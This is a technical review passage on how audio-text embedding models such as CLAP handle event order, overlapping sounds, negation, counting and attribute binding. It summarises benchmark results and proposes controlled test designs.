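MuQ-MuLan's results show why the paired design matters. On Cheng and Lerch's unedited recordings, each of which has only one correct caption, the model chose the right order of entry 38.3% of the time. On the paired mixes, it scored 49.7%. A preference for certain captions, whatever the recording, could explain both figures, because it cancels out in the paired test. The 38.3% score alone would have suggested that the model had learned order backwards.

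### Embedding models built from language models

*ReasonAudio* compares CLAP with a newer kind of embedding model, adapted from a multimodal language model (one that takes sound or images as well as text). The adapted model still produces one vector for a recording and one for a query, and ranks recordings by cosine similarity.

The benchmark has 200 queries about order and a pool of 10,000 synthetic clips, each made from up to eight separate sounds. On average, only 1.6 clips satisfy each query. CLAP returned a correct clip first for 3.5% of the queries. Three of the newer models did much better: OmniEmbed-7B reached 24.5%, LCO-Embedding-7B 23.0% and e5-omni-7B 22.0%.

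These figures reflect sound recognition as well as order, because a model that mistakes a kettle for a whistle will also return the wrong clip. *ReasonAudio* therefore includes a smaller test with 40 queries about order. Each query has two candidate clips that contain the required sounds, but only one has them in the right order. OmniEmbed-7B chose correctly for 27 of the 40 queries (67.5%). Guessing would rarely score that high, though 40 queries are too few for a precise estimate. The language model that OmniEmbed-7B was adapted from scored 85%, so some of the ability to judge order doesn't carry over to comparing vectors.

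CLAP was not in the smaller test, so part of its 21-point deficit in the full search may come from weaker recognition of sounds. But the other tests clearly show that CLAP fails on order. OmniEmbed-7B's 67.5% suggests that a model can compare single vectors and still respond to order. Wu and colleagues' 2023 finding therefore still holds for the standard CLAP models, but does not extend to every embedding model.

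Event order is difficult even without audio. *ReasonAudio* also replaced each clip with a correct written description of its sounds and their timing. Qwen3-Embedding, a text-only embedding model, then ranked the right item first for 65% of the order queries. A system that recognised every sound perfectly but relied on this text model would still have failed on about a third of them.

Other recent work improves the timing information in CLAP-like models but measures localisation, the ability to find when a described sound occurs, rather than sensitivity to event order. *TACOS* (2025) provides 12,358 recordings with 47,748 captions tied to specific stretches of audio, and trains a model to match each caption to its stretch. *SCLAP* (Kaloga and Kodrasi, 2026) aligns the sequence of audio frames with the sequence of words during training, and reports better localisation than CLAP. This is useful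 for long recordings, but a model that can locate a bark and a voice may still fail to check their order against "before" or "after" in a caption. For retrieval, the SCLAP model can still compare one pooled vector per recording with one per caption, so only a test with reversed captions could show whether that comparison has become sensitive to order.

### Overlapping sounds

Papers often discuss simultaneity together with order, but a model could detect simultaneity without representing order. If a dog barks while a man speaks, some moments of the recording contain both sounds, whereas none do if one sound follows the other. An audio encoder that averages over time can preserve this difference, even though it loses the difference between dog-then-man and man-then-dog. The captions also use different words ("while" or "then"), so even a bag-of-words scorer could learn to detect overlap.

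It is uncertain whether CLAP has learned this. In the full *ReasonAudio* search, it returned a correct clip first for 9.5% of queries about overlap and 3.5% of queries about order. But the two sets of queries are not matched for difficulty. The pool has 6,000 clips with sounds in sequence and 4,000 with overlapping sounds, so an order query may have more clips that nearly match it. The newer models also show no consistent advantage for either task. LCO-Embedding-7B did better on overlap (29.5%, against 23.0% for order), while e5-omni-7B did far worse (7.0% against 22.0%). In the two-choice test, OmniEmbed-7B scored about 75% on overlap, getting only three or four more queries right than on order.

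In CompA-order, 100 of the 400 items include a recording in which the sounds overlap. Separate results for the overlapping recordings would show whether CLAP can at least tell "amidst" from "succeeded by", but Ghosh and colleagues combine all 400 items in a single score.

Cheng and Lerch's edited mixes combine overlap and order. Both mixes of a song contain overlap and differ only in which instrument starts first, so detecting overlap but not order would not help a model on this test.

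### Three or more events

Most of the evidence comes from sequences of two events. CompA-order has no sequences longer than that, and Ghosh and colleagues leave them for future work. Wang and colleagues tested three events, and CLAP preferred the correct description in 53.7% of 200 cases. The sampling error is about ±7 points, so this result is indistinguishable from guessing.

Complete reversal is also a fairly easy test of a longer sequence. Three events can occur in six orders, and Wang and colleagues compared the correct one with only one of the five wrong ones. A model that detected only which sound came first could choose "dog, man, car" over "car, man, dog", but it could not distinguish the correct order from "dog, car, man". Even if CLAP later did well on a reversal test, testers would need to try the other orders before concluding that it represented the whole sequence.

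Failure on longer sequences can have other causes, though. Wang and colleagues also tried a method that measures timing explicitly. It splits the recording into one track per event, uses each track's volume to find when the event starts, and compares the result with the description. Its accuracy was at most 79.6% with two events and never exceeded 57.6% with three. Three-event recordings are evidently hard even for a system designed to detect order, so CLAP's near-chance score on them is weaker evidence of insensitivity to order than its score on two-event recordings.

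People also find long sequences harder. In *ReasonAudio*, listeners had to pick the best of six clips for each query. They were right 82% of the time on order, their lowest score on any of the paper's six tasks, compared with 94% on overlap and 100% on negation.

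## Negation: what the tests found and how far repairs go

The listeners in *ReasonAudio* had no trouble with negation. CLAP models score at about chance on order, but far below chance on some questions about negation. A caption that says a sound is absent still has to name it, which moves the caption's vector towards recordings that contain the sound.

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues described this tendency in models that match images with text and called it affirmation bias. Kuan and Lee modeled NegEval-Audio, published in July 2026, on that paper's benchmark, NegBench.

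### Finding sounds that are absent

Captions rarely list every sound in a recording, so a clip may contain speech even if its caption doesn't mention any. Kuan and Lee therefore had to determine separately which sounds were absent from the AudioCaps and Clotho test clips.

First, a language model extracts the sounds mentioned in a caption, such as the barking and the rain in "A dog barking while rain is falling". It then lists sounds that the caption omits but that could plausibly occur in the same scene, such as human speech, a passing car or thunder. Random sounds would make unrealistic queries. Finally, the audio language model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B checks the recording for each listed sound, and Kuan and Lee keep only those it classifies as absent.

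A human annotator checked 460 of these sounds in 200 clips and agreed that 445 (96.7%) were absent. An error rate of about 3% is much too low to explain the results below. Qwen2.5-Omni only has to detect sounds and never interprets a negated sentence, so the method isn't circular.

Two tests use the verified sounds. One adds a negation to an ordinary search query, and the other has a model choose among four descriptions of a recording.

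### Four options and a score near zero

In the multiple-choice test, the model's answer is the option whose vector is closest to the recording's. Chance is 25%. There are three types of question:

- **Affirmation:** The right option describes only sounds that are present. Wrong options add an absent sound or leave out a present one.
- **Negation:** The right option denies an absent sound. Wrong options reverse the logic, for example by denying a sound that is present.
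- **Hybrid:** The right option affirms what is present and denies what is absent, as in "A dog is barking while rain is falling, with no human speech present". A wrong option may say that human speech can be heard.

Kuan and Lee tested five LAION-CLAP checkpoints, two versions of M2D-CLAP (a CLAP variant also trained on partly masked audio) and WAVE-7B, an embedding model adapted from a multimodal language model. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with ranges for models with several checkpoints.

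| | Affirmation | Negation | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AudioCaps** | | | |
| LAION-CLAP | 74.1 to 85.4 | 0.3 to 1.1 | 29.6 to 47.8 |
| M2D-CLAP | 67.4 to 69.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 14.0 to 24.2 |
| WAVE-7B | 78.3 | 0.9 | 51.3 |
| **Clotho** | | | |
| LAION-CLAP | 49.0 to 66.5 | 1.9 to 7.1 | 31.3 to 49.9 |
| M2D-CLAP | 41.1 to 42.7 | 3.9 to 4.9 | 19.7 to 23.7 |
| WAVE-7B | 75.0 | 5.3 | 49.2 |

The models recognise the sounds well enough to answer most affirmation questions on AudioCaps, but they get almost every negation question wrong. One might expect a model that had learned nothing about negation to score 25%, but the scores are much lower because of how the options are built.

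Take a recording of a dog in the rain, with nobody speaking. These illustrative options follow NegBench's templates for a negation question:

| Option | True? | Is the named sound in the recording? |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no human speech" | Yes | No |
| "There is no dog barking" | No | Yes |
| "There is no rain" | No | Yes |
| "There is human speech" | No | No |

A bag-of-words scorer that gives "no" little weight, like the additive toy in the first section, will choose an option that names the dog or the rain. The right option names only a sound that isn't there, so it ties for the lowest score, and the scorer gets 0%. Choosing the lowest-scoring option instead wouldn't fix this, because the option that correctly denies speech still ties with the one that falsely claims it.

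Image models make the same mistake. Alhamoud and colleagues found that when most of the models answered wrongly, they frequently picked sentences that denied the presence of a visible object. On one set of photographs, CLIP correctly answered 82% of affirmation questions and 3% of negation questions.

On hybrid questions, the right option and some of the wrong ones name the same sounds. A bag-of-words scorer can't separate them, so small differences in wording decide the result. This may be why hybrid accuracy varies so much between models that all fail on pure negation.

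The average of the three types can hide a failure on negation. On AudioCaps, one LAION-CLAP checkpoint scores 81.1% on affirmation and 0.6% on negation, yet its average of 43.2% looks like a modest success against 25%. Testers should report each type separately.

### How much of the retrieval drop comes from the added words

The retrieval test takes an ordinary caption and adds a phrase ruling out one sound that the recording doesn't contain. A language model then smooths the wording, producing queries such as "A dog barking while rain is falling, with no human speech". The pool of recordings and the correct answer stay the same. The table gives R@1 in per cent.

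| | AudioCaps, ordinary | AudioCaps, with denial | Clotho, ordinary | Clotho, with denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight checkpoints | 34.1 | 26.1 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| LAION-CLAP, music-speech-audioset | 35.0 | 21.7 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| LAION-CLAP, 630k-best | 31.4 | 26.3 | 15.3 | 16.1 |
| M2D-CLAP-2025 | 40.9 | 29.9 | 18.9 | 16.2 |
| WAVE-7B | 44.0 | 39.6 | 26.6 | 22.1 |

The added denial is true of the target recording, and the rest of the query still describes it, so if a model ignored the denial, its performance would not change. A drop in performance can therefore show that the denial does harm, but a model with no drop might be ignoring negation.

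The drop may not come from negation, because the queries are also longer than the originals and have been reworded by a language model. Either change could hurt the performance of a model that is sensitive to phrasing.

CLAP models are sensitive to phrasing. In *CORA*, Woo, Kong and colleagues (2026) rewrote captions as commands, questions, indirect requests, key phrases and statements without changing their meaning, and tracked the rank of the target recording. In a pool combining four datasets, LAION-CLAP ranked the AudioCaps targets about 50 places lower on average after the rewriting, while MS-CLAP ranked them about 110 places higher. A few very large moves can dominate an average rank, so these figures don't translate into points of R@1. Still, given these shifts, some of LAION-CLAP's loss is probably unrelated to negation. In *Do Audio-Language Models Understand Linguistic Variations?*,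 Selvakumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) also found that CLAP models struggle with reworded queries. Training on paraphrases improved retrieval by 0.8% to 13%.

Tests on images gave similar results. In Alhamoud and colleagues' tests, adding negation to captions lowered CLIP's R@5 by 6.8 points. Further training on ordinary captions reduced that drop to 4.3 points, although CLIP's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 39.2% to 34.7%. Training on captions with added negation reduced the drop to 0.7 points, so training on ordinary captions achieved about two fifths of that improvement.

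*Omni-Embed-Audio* (Yoo, Shin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that naming the unwanted sound does harm. The researchers wrote queries such as "Heavy rain and wind on metal surfaces without thunder or engine noise" and paired each query's target with a hard negative, a recording that sounds similar but has a clearly different caption. LAION-CLAP ranked the target above the hard negative for 68.7% of the queries. A model can often do this from the description of the wanted sounds alone, so the result is not clear evidence that LAION-CLAP handles negation. When the researchers deleted the exclusion clause, every model they tested, including their own models built from multimodal language models, became better at keeping the hard negative out of the results.

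Word order does have some influence. Yoo and colleagues also shuffled the exclusion queries, keeping every word, including "without". In the normal order, one of their models ranked the target an average of 22.5 places above the hard negative. After shuffling, the target ranked 7.2 places below it. CLAP's text encoders showed a similar drop. The encoders apparently give an excluded sound less weight than a wanted one, but the weight is still positive. The cause could be the word "without" or the exclusion's position, which is usually at the end of the query. Testing queries that begin with the exclusion would help separate these explanations.

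The exact share of the NegEval-Audio drop that comes from naming the absent sound is unknown. A tester could measure it by adding three endings to the same captions: "with no human speech", "with human speech", and a phrase of similar length that names no sound. If the neutral ending caused most of the drop, the problem would be sensitivity to wording. Affirmation bias would be the better explanation if "with no human speech" caused nearly as large a drop as "with human speech".

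Recall is also a flawed measure of negation because several items in a pool may satisfy a query, but the benchmark counts only one as correct. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) addressed this for images by using a multimodal language model to check whether each result showed the right scene and whether it contained the forbidden object. CLIP's R@1 on NegBench was 24%, but by this check 47.2% of its top results showed the right scene, and 40.3% did so without the forbidden object. Most of the scene-matching images therefore satisfied the negation, although many would have lacked the object even if CLIP had ignored the negation.

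Matching clips that weren't labelled as correct can't easily explain the drop in NegEval-Audio, because any clip that matches the caption with the added negation also matches the original caption. But R@K doesn't measure how many of the wrongly retrieved clips contained the excluded sound. These could be counted with an audio language model, since Kuan and Lee already use one to detect sounds.

### Changing one sound and one word

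Kuan and Lee also ran a controlled experiment that avoids most of these problems. They built 1,000 pairs of ten-second recordings from ESC-50, a collection of labelled environmental sounds. Both recordings in a pair contain the same two sounds, one after the other. One also has the forbidden sound, Y, laid over it, while the other has a filler sound from the same broad category, with similar loudness and at the same point in the clip.

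The query names the two shared sounds (P) and denies the third (Y), in the form "P, with no Y". Kuan and Lee compare its vector with the vectors of several other texts. The affirmative version is "P, with Y". A paraphrase reverses the order of the two shared sounds and replaces "no" with "without". A content swap replaces one of the shared sounds with a different sound, and an unrelated query comes from a different item.

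Kuan and Lee place the affirmative version on a scale where the unrelated query is 0 and the paraphrase is 1:

$$A = \frac{c_{\text{with}} - c_{\text{other}}}{c_{\text{same}} - c_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $A$ is the normalised affinity, and $c_{\text{with}}$, $c_{\text{same}}$ and $c_{\text{other}}$ are the negated query's cosine similarities to the affirmative version, the paraphrase and the unrelated query. For example, invented similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, in that order, give $A$ = 0.75/0.70, or 1.07. The five LAION-CLAP checkpoints also averaged 1.07, so the text with the opposite meaning was slightly closer to the query than the text with the same meaning.

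The value is probably above 1 partly because the paraphrase changes more of the wording than the affirmative version does. This is still a flaw in the encoder, since removing "no" should change a representation of meaning more than a harmless rewording does.

Kuan and Lee also found that removing the negation moved the vector only 30% as far as the content swap did. When they moved the negation from one sound to another, the resulting texts had an average similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.58 after a content swap (cosine distances of 0.30 and 0.42). The embedding therefore depends somewhat on which sound is negated, though Kuan and Lee call the link weak, which seems fair.

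Small differences between text vectors can still produce the right ranking, as the first section explained, so the recordings have to settle the matter. For each pair, Kuan and Lee calculate the margin

$$m(q) = s(q,a_Y) - s(q,a_{\text{filler}})$$

where $q$ is the query, $s$ is cosine similarity and $a_Y$ is the recording with the forbidden sound. A model that understood the query would give a negative margin. LAION-CLAP's average was +0.018, so on average it favoured the recording that the query ruled out. Used as a reward, such a score would encourage a generator to add a sound that the prompt forbids.

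With the affirmative query, the average margin was +0.072, so the negation removed three quarters of the preference for Y but did not reverse it. The two margins had a correlation of 0.76 across the 1,000 items, so items with a stronger preference for Y under "with Y" also tended to have a stronger one under "with no Y". LAION-CLAP scores "no Y" like a weaker mention of Y, which fits the shuffling results.

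The experiment also suggests that deleting the denial would help. A query naming only P would mention neither Y nor the filler, and the two are matched in category and loudness, so its average margin should be close to zero. Adding "with no Y" moves the margin in the wrong direction.

WAVE-7B does no better here, despite its language-model backbone and its smaller drop on AudioCaps retrieval. Its normalised affinity is 1.05, and removing the negation moves its text vector only 12% as far as a content swap does. Its margin is +0.016 for the negated query and +0.022 for the affirmative one, so the negation removes only about a quarter of the preference. The correlation between the two margins is 0.94. The original language model may well handle "no" correctly when it writes an answer, but the vectors that WAVE compares retain little of that ability.

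### Subtracting the forbidden sound

One possible repair needs no training. If the query's vector contains too much of the forbidden sound, a search tool can subtract some of it. Kuan and Lee compute

$$e^* = e_C - \lambda\, e_{\text{neg}}$$

where $e_C$ is the vector of the full caption, $e_{\text{neg}}$ is the vector of the forbidden sound on its own, and $\lambda$ is 0.2 in their main experiments. This is a form of steering, which changes a model's internal or output vectors without changing its weights.

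In a search, the method amounts to a penalty on the score. If all the vectors have length 1, then for any recording $a$

$$e^* \cdot a = s(C,a) - 0.2\, s(\text{neg},a)$$

The length of $e^*$ is the same for every recording, so dividing by it doesn't change the ranking. The ranking therefore depends only on each recording's similarity to the caption minus a fifth of its similarity to the forbidden sound.

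Here is an illustration with invented numbers, for the query "a dog barks, with no speech":

| Recording | Similarity to the query | Similarity to "speech" | Score after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog only | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Dog and speech | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Before steering, the recording with speech ranks first. The penalty lowers its score by 0.14, and the right recording moves ahead. But if the original similarities had been 0.80 for the right recording and 0.99 for the one with speech, the steered scores would have been 0.80 and 0.85, and the wrong recording would still have ranked first. In general, the ranking changes only if a fifth of the difference in similarity to the forbidden sound exceeds the wrong recording's lead. For a lead of 0.018, the average in the ESC-50 experiment, that difference has to be more than 0.09.

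Steering raised average R@5 for queries with a denial by 1.2 points on AudioCaps and 1.7 points on Clotho, with changes for individual models ranging from −1.3 to +4.3 points. Kuan and Lee call these gains marginal. That is true on AudioCaps, where the denial had lowered R@5 by 9.7 points, but on Clotho the drop was only 2.6 points, so steering recovered about two thirds of it.

The multiple-choice results vary more between models. WAVE-7B's average accuracy rose from 43.5% to 54.5% on AudioCaps and from 42.2% to 52.4% on Clotho. For the CLAP and M2D-CLAP checkpoints, the changes were between −0.7 and +3.5 points.

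A larger $\lambda$ can make retrieval much worse. On AudioCaps, M2D-CLAP-2025 does best at $\lambda = 0.5$, with an R@5 of 67.1%. One LAION-CLAP checkpoint scores 60.3% without steering, 36.8% at $\lambda = 1$ and 1.9% at $\lambda = 5$. The vectors of different sounds overlap, so subtracting speech also removes part of what the query has in common with other sounds. With a very large $\lambda$, the search mainly returns recordings that are unlike speech, whether or not they contain a dog.

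Under very strong steering, WAVE-7B's multiple-choice average settles at 33.3% on both datasets. A model that answered every question of one type correctly and all others wrongly would get the same score, so the steering may have replaced one bias with another.

The main practical obstacle is that the method only works if the words naming the excluded sound are already identified. In NegEval-Audio the researchers know which words these are because they added the negation themselves, but a search tool would have to find them in the user's query. That is easy for "rain without thunder" and harder for "quiet except for a clock", where "except for" introduces the wanted sound. Kuan and Lee tested only one excluded sound per query and did not try nested or combined negations.

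A tool that can find the denial can also delete it. In NegEval-Audio, deletion would roughly restore the original caption. Average R@5 on AudioCaps is 69.5% for the original captions, compared with about 61% after steering. But deletion alone doesn't exclude the unwanted sound, so a search for "rain" would still return thunderstorms. A tool could instead search for the wanted sounds and subtract a penalty for similarity to the unwanted one. Kuan and Lee's method keeps the denial in the caption, so their results don't show how well this would work.

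For images, Sammani and colleagues steer without needing the name of the forbidden object. They trained a linear classifier to tell 4,000 captions from negated versions of them, using the internal states of CLIP's text encoder. It reached at least 99% accuracy at the fourth layer. The encoder therefore registers negation, but a classifier could reach that accuracy by detecting words such as "no" without distinguishing what they apply to. They then pushed the encoder's states in the direction the classifier had found. On a set of simple queries, this raised the share of top results with the right scene and no forbidden object from 44.9% to 54.3%, according to their largest judge model. A version of CLIP trained on 12 million examples with negation scored 53.1%, though two smaller judges rated it slightly above steering. If CLAP's text encoders have a similar direction, a search tool could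 use this method without identifying the forbidden sound, but it would still have to detect that a query contains a negation.

### Training on negated music captions

Music captions rarely mention what a track lacks, because researchers usually generate them from tags, which list what is present. In *Towards Effective Negation Modeling in Joint Audio-Text Models for Music*, Vasilakis, Bittner and Pauwels (2026) tried to fix this by adding negation during training. They trained CLAP models from scratch on the Million Song Dataset with synthetic captions, and tested two methods separately and together.

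The simpler method inserts a negated tag. It picks a tag that the caption doesn't contain, puts a word such as "no" or "not" before it, and places it somewhere in the caption. "A rock tune with guitar and bass" might become "A rock tune with guitar and bass no drums". The result may be ungrammatical, but it should still be true of the song. (Tag collections leave out many tags that apply, so some songs with a "no drums" caption will have drums.)

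The other method negates every tag that is in the caption, as in "A not rock tune with no guitar and without bass", and uses a second loss to push this fully negated caption away from the original:

$$L_{\text{diss}} = 1 + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{e_{c_i}\cdot e_{\bar c_i}}{\lVert e_{c_i}\rVert\,\lVert e_{\bar c_i}\rVert}$$

$B$ is the number of captions in the batch, $e_{c_i}$ is the vector of an original caption and $e_{\bar c_i}$ is the vector of its fully negated version. The loss is 2 if the two vectors always point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite. The total training loss is $L_{\text{CLAP}} + k\,L_{\text{diss}}$, where the weight $k$ controls how much the separation matters.

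Vasilakis and colleagues tested the models on 512 songs, with three versions of each caption: the original, one with every tag negated and one with half the tags negated. Their first measure was R@10, the share of captions for which the original song appears in the top ten results. Both negated versions are false, so a model that understands negation should rarely return the original song for either. For the ordinary CLAP model, negation lowered R@10 only slightly. Inserting negated tags in training made the drop somewhat larger. With the dissimilarity loss at $k = 0.01$, R@10 fell to about zero for both negated versions and changed little for the original captions.

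The second measure is how often the more accurate of two captions for the same song scores higher. The ordinary model performed at chance (50%). With the dissimilarity loss, the model nearly always ranked the original caption above both negated versions, but it could not rank the half-negated caption above the fully negated one.

The formula suggests why. The loss is computed only on original and fully negated captions, so it doesn't constrain where half-negated captions go. A model can satisfy it by moving any caption that contains "no", "not" or "without" to a distant region, regardless of which tags those words apply to. Half-negated captions contain the same words, so they end up there too. Alhamoud and colleagues found a similar collapse in ConCLIP, an image model that its developers had trained specifically on negation. It gave nearly the same vector to all negated captions, whichever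 object was negated.

Combining the two methods helps a little. The inserted tags create captions that contain a negation but still match the song, so "no" is no longer a reliable sign of a mismatch. With both methods, the model ranked the half-negated caption above the fully negated one in about 60% of cases. Increasing $k$ improved the separation between original and fully negated captions but made the half-negated comparison worse.

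The near-perfect scores on the other comparisons don't necessarily show that a model understands negation. Every negated caption in this evaluation is less accurate than the original, so a model could succeed by giving a low score to any caption that contains a negation word. Such a model would be useless for someone searching for "rock with no vocals", because it would give instrumental tracks low scores too. A fair test would include songs for which the negated caption is correct, as NegEval-Audio does with its recordings.

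## Counts and attribute binding: what the tests found

There is far less direct evidence on counting than on order or negation. The clearest result comes from one task in Microsoft's first CLAP paper, and a 2026 benchmark includes hand claps among many other sounds. Attribute binding has its own test, CompA-attribute, but it contains only 200 items.

### Counting speakers and claps

In 2022, Elizalde and colleagues tested whether MS-CLAP could count the speakers in a recording. The model compared each recording with eleven captions, one for every number of speakers from zero to ten. It chose correctly 17.9% of the time, against 9% for guessing.

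A model could score 18.2%, twice the chance level and slightly more than MS-CLAP scored, without any counting. Suppose it detects when nobody is speaking and otherwise picks at random among the other ten captions. If each number is equally common, it gets all of the recordings without speech right and a tenth of the others, which adds up to 2/11 of the total.

With supervised training, accuracy rose to 77.8% in the best set-up. Elizalde and colleagues added a small classifier to the audio encoder and, in some set-ups, trained the encoder further. The result therefore shows that the encoder can learn to count speakers, but not that the original CLAP vector contained the number of speakers. Elizalde and colleagues also note that their training captions describe very little about human speech, so the result may not carry over to barks or knocks.

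*Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) comes closest to directly testing CLAP on repeated events. Its benchmark gave Microsoft's CLAP 2,242 recordings of everyday sounds and 23 descriptions to choose from, including "a single hand clap", "two hands clapping twice in quick succession" and "hands clapping three times in quick succession". CLAP chose a description from the right broad category, such as claps or sirens, 89.1% of the time, but the exact description only 54.5%.

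CLAP's total score is little evidence of whether it can count claps. The 23 descriptions fall into eleven categories of one to four descriptions each. A model that matched CLAP's accuracy on categories but guessed among the descriptions within each one would be exactly right about 43% of the time. If it could also tell a meow from a purr, a growl from a howl and boiling water from a whistling kettle, it would reach about 54%, almost exactly CLAP's score, without being able to count claps. Other combinations of abilities would give the same total, including some in which CLAP counts well. Abdoli and colleagues also publish a confusion matrix for CLAP, and its three clap rows are the part relevant to counting.

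Even good results on those rows would need a follow-up, because the descriptions differ in more than the number. Every description except the single clap's includes "in quick succession", and only the double clap's mentions "two hands".

### How well other systems count

Audio language models also count poorly. In *UNICBench*, Rong, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 2,905 counting questions about 2,069 recordings. Of the questions it answered with a number, each model got between 2.0% and 48.0% exactly right. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest but answered only 64% of the questions, so it got about 31% of the full set right. Voxtral-mini answered nearly all of them and got 36% right.

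About two thirds of the questions ask how many events are in an environmental recording, and these recordings average 1.56 events. If every recording has at least one, a program that always answered "one" would be off by 0.56 on average. The best model's average error on these questions was 0.6.

A model that has some skill with event order can still be poor at counting. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B matched every recording to its caption in almost half of the CompA-order items, but it gave the exact count in only 7.9% of cases here.

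Text-to-audio generators also get stated counts wrong. *PicoAudio* (2024) tested them on prompts that specified how many times each event should happen. The baselines, which *Overview of the Amphion Toolkit (v0.2)* (2025) names as AudioLDM2 and Audit, were off by about two occurrences per event and tended to repeat events too often. PicoAudio's own model was off by 0.54 for prompts with one kind of event and 0.71 for prompts with several. That model turns the timing in a prompt into a grid that marks when each event should sound, in steps of 40 milliseconds. A version trained without the grid was more accurate than the baselines but less accurate than the full model.

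These counting errors show that a reward sensitive to counts would have mistakes to correct. They don't measure CLAP itself, because a generator can get a number wrong for many reasons.

Checking a generator's count also requires a reliable counter. PicoAudio's results come from an automatic detector that misses some events. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026), which tests whether speech generators repeat a word the requested number of times, rejects the speech recogniser Whisper large-v3 as a counter. Whisper's decoder predicts likely text as it transcribes, and it hallucinates on this kind of repetitive audio.

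*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (Paiss and colleagues, 2023) improved counting in CLIP, an image-text model, by training it to reject captions with the wrong number, such as one that mentions six dogs for a picture of three. This doesn't show that the same training would work for CLAP, because barks follow one another in time, while the objects in a picture are all visible at once.

### A test with repeated barks

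Anyone with a CLAP model and an audio editor can test how the model handles repeated events. The tester cuts out about 100 single barks, each shorter than a second, and makes five ten-second recordings from each, with one, two, three, four and five copies of the bark placed at random times over the same quiet background. The copies must not overlap, and all must fall within the audio that the encoder receives. The captions are "a dog barks one time", "a dog barks two times" and so on up to five.

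For each bark, the model scores all 25 combinations of recording and caption. The tester picks the highest-scoring caption for each recording and enters the choices in a confusion matrix, with the true number in the rows and the chosen number in the columns. Most choices fall on the diagonal if the model can distinguish counts, but they fall in a single column if it favors one number word regardless of the recording.

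Overall accuracy is easy to misread, as it was for the speakers. The table shows the accuracy to expect from models that have limited abilities and guess evenly among the options they can't rule out.

| What the model can do | Exactly right | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guesses at random) | 20% | 1.6 |
| Nothing (always chooses "three") | 20% | 1.2 |
| Tell one bark from several | 40% | 1.0 |
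| Recognise one and two, but not larger numbers | 60% | 0.53 |

An accuracy of 40% is therefore twice the chance level, but it might only reflect an ability to tell one bark from several. The captions make that easier because only the one-bark caption has "time" in the singular, so the results for two to five barks are a better test of counting.

A preference for certain number words can also hide an ability to count. Here are invented similarities for one bark, with only three numbers to keep the table small:

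| | "one time" | "two times" | "three times" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bark | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Two barks | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Three barks | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

"Two times" wins in every row, so the model is right once in three. To remove the preference, the tester subtracts each caption's average over the recordings:

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_{kj}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the recording with $i$ barks and the caption with number $j$, and $n$ is the number of recordings. The column averages are about 0.39, 0.45 and 0.43. After the subtraction, every row has its highest value on the diagonal, so the model did respond to the number of barks.

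Search and rewards both depend on comparing recordings for the same caption, which means comparing scores within a column. In the example, the highest score in each column is already in the right place, because a preference for a caption affects all its scores equally. A preference for certain recordings would distort these comparisons, which is why loudness matters here.

Five barks contain five times as much energy as one, a difference of 7 decibels. A model that gave louder recordings higher scores with captions containing "five times" would appear to count. Equalising the total energy leaves another clue, because each of the five barks is then 7 decibels quieter than the single one. A better control is to change the volume of each whole recording at random, over a range much wider than 7 decibels.

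Total duration is harder to control, because more barks mean more seconds of barking. One solution is to put five sounds in every recording and replace the missing barks with knocks, so that a recording with two barks has three knocks. This keeps the amount of sound roughly constant but changes the proportion of barking, and even the additive scorer in the first section responds to proportions. It is therefore better to also test recordings of barks alone, where the proportion stays constant. A model that relied only on the total amount of sound or only on the proportion of barking would then fail one of the two versions.

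Exact copies of a bark are also unnatural. A second test set, with different barks from the same dog, would show whether the result depends on using exact copies.

With 100 barks there are 500 choices, so the sampling error around 20% is about ±3.5 points if the choices are independent. They aren't fully independent, because each bark is used in five recordings, so the tester should calculate the uncertainty from the variation between barks.

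### Sounds with no clear unit

A bark is easy to count, but one "train" could mean a passing train, a blast of the horn or a single click of the wheels. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) addresses this ambiguity in its instructions to a language model that writes counting questions. The model must first check that the recording has distinct events, such as barks, gunshots or footsteps, and must reject continuous sounds such as wind or static.

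*Listen, Think, and Understand* (2023) introduced LTU, an audio language model, and asked it how often a sound occurred in a recording made of either one ESC-50 clip or the same clip twice. The doubling was meant to avoid the problem of deciding what counts as one occurrence. One clip may already contain three barks, but the doubled recording should contain twice as many occurrences whatever the unit, so LTU's answer for it should be twice its answer for the single clip.

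| Sound | Ratio of answers, two clips to one | Correlation with number of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 2.5 | 0.81 |
| Brushing teeth | 2.6 | 0.79 |
| Helicopter | 2.1 | 0.77 |
| Siren | 2.0 | 0.58 |
| Train | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| Toilet flush | 0.98 | −0.03 |
| Frog | 0.92 | −0.18 |

The paper suggests that LTU fails on some sounds because they have no defined number of occurrences. That explanation fits the train but not the rest of the table. A helicopter has no clearer unit than a train, yet LTU's answer for it roughly doubled. A frog's croaks are often distinct, yet LTU's answer for the frog didn't rise at all. Doubling the clip also doubles its length, so a model that gave higher numbers for longer recordings would do well on this test.

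A fair counting test names the unit in the caption, such as "a train horn sounds three times" rather than "three trains". People should be able to agree on the count before using it to test a model.

### What CompA-attribute counts as an attribute

In CompA-attribute, Ghosh and colleagues use "attribute" for anything a caption attaches to a sound. Often it is the source, as in the pair "A crowd speaks and a man cheers" and "A crowd cheers and a man speaks". Sometimes it is a quality, as when "static hiss" and "random notes" become "static notes" and "random hiss".

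Speech and other human sounds make up about two thirds of the sounds Ghosh and colleagues tallied in the benchmark. A score on CompA-attribute therefore mainly reflects whether a model can match people to the noises they make, and much less whether it can handle loudness, pitch or distance.

The two recordings in a binding item contain different sounds even if the captions use the same words, because a crying baby doesn't sound like a crying man. In CompA-order, the two recordings contain the same sounds in a different order, such as a dog followed by a man and a man followed by a dog. An audio encoder that discarded all timing could still tell the binding recordings apart.

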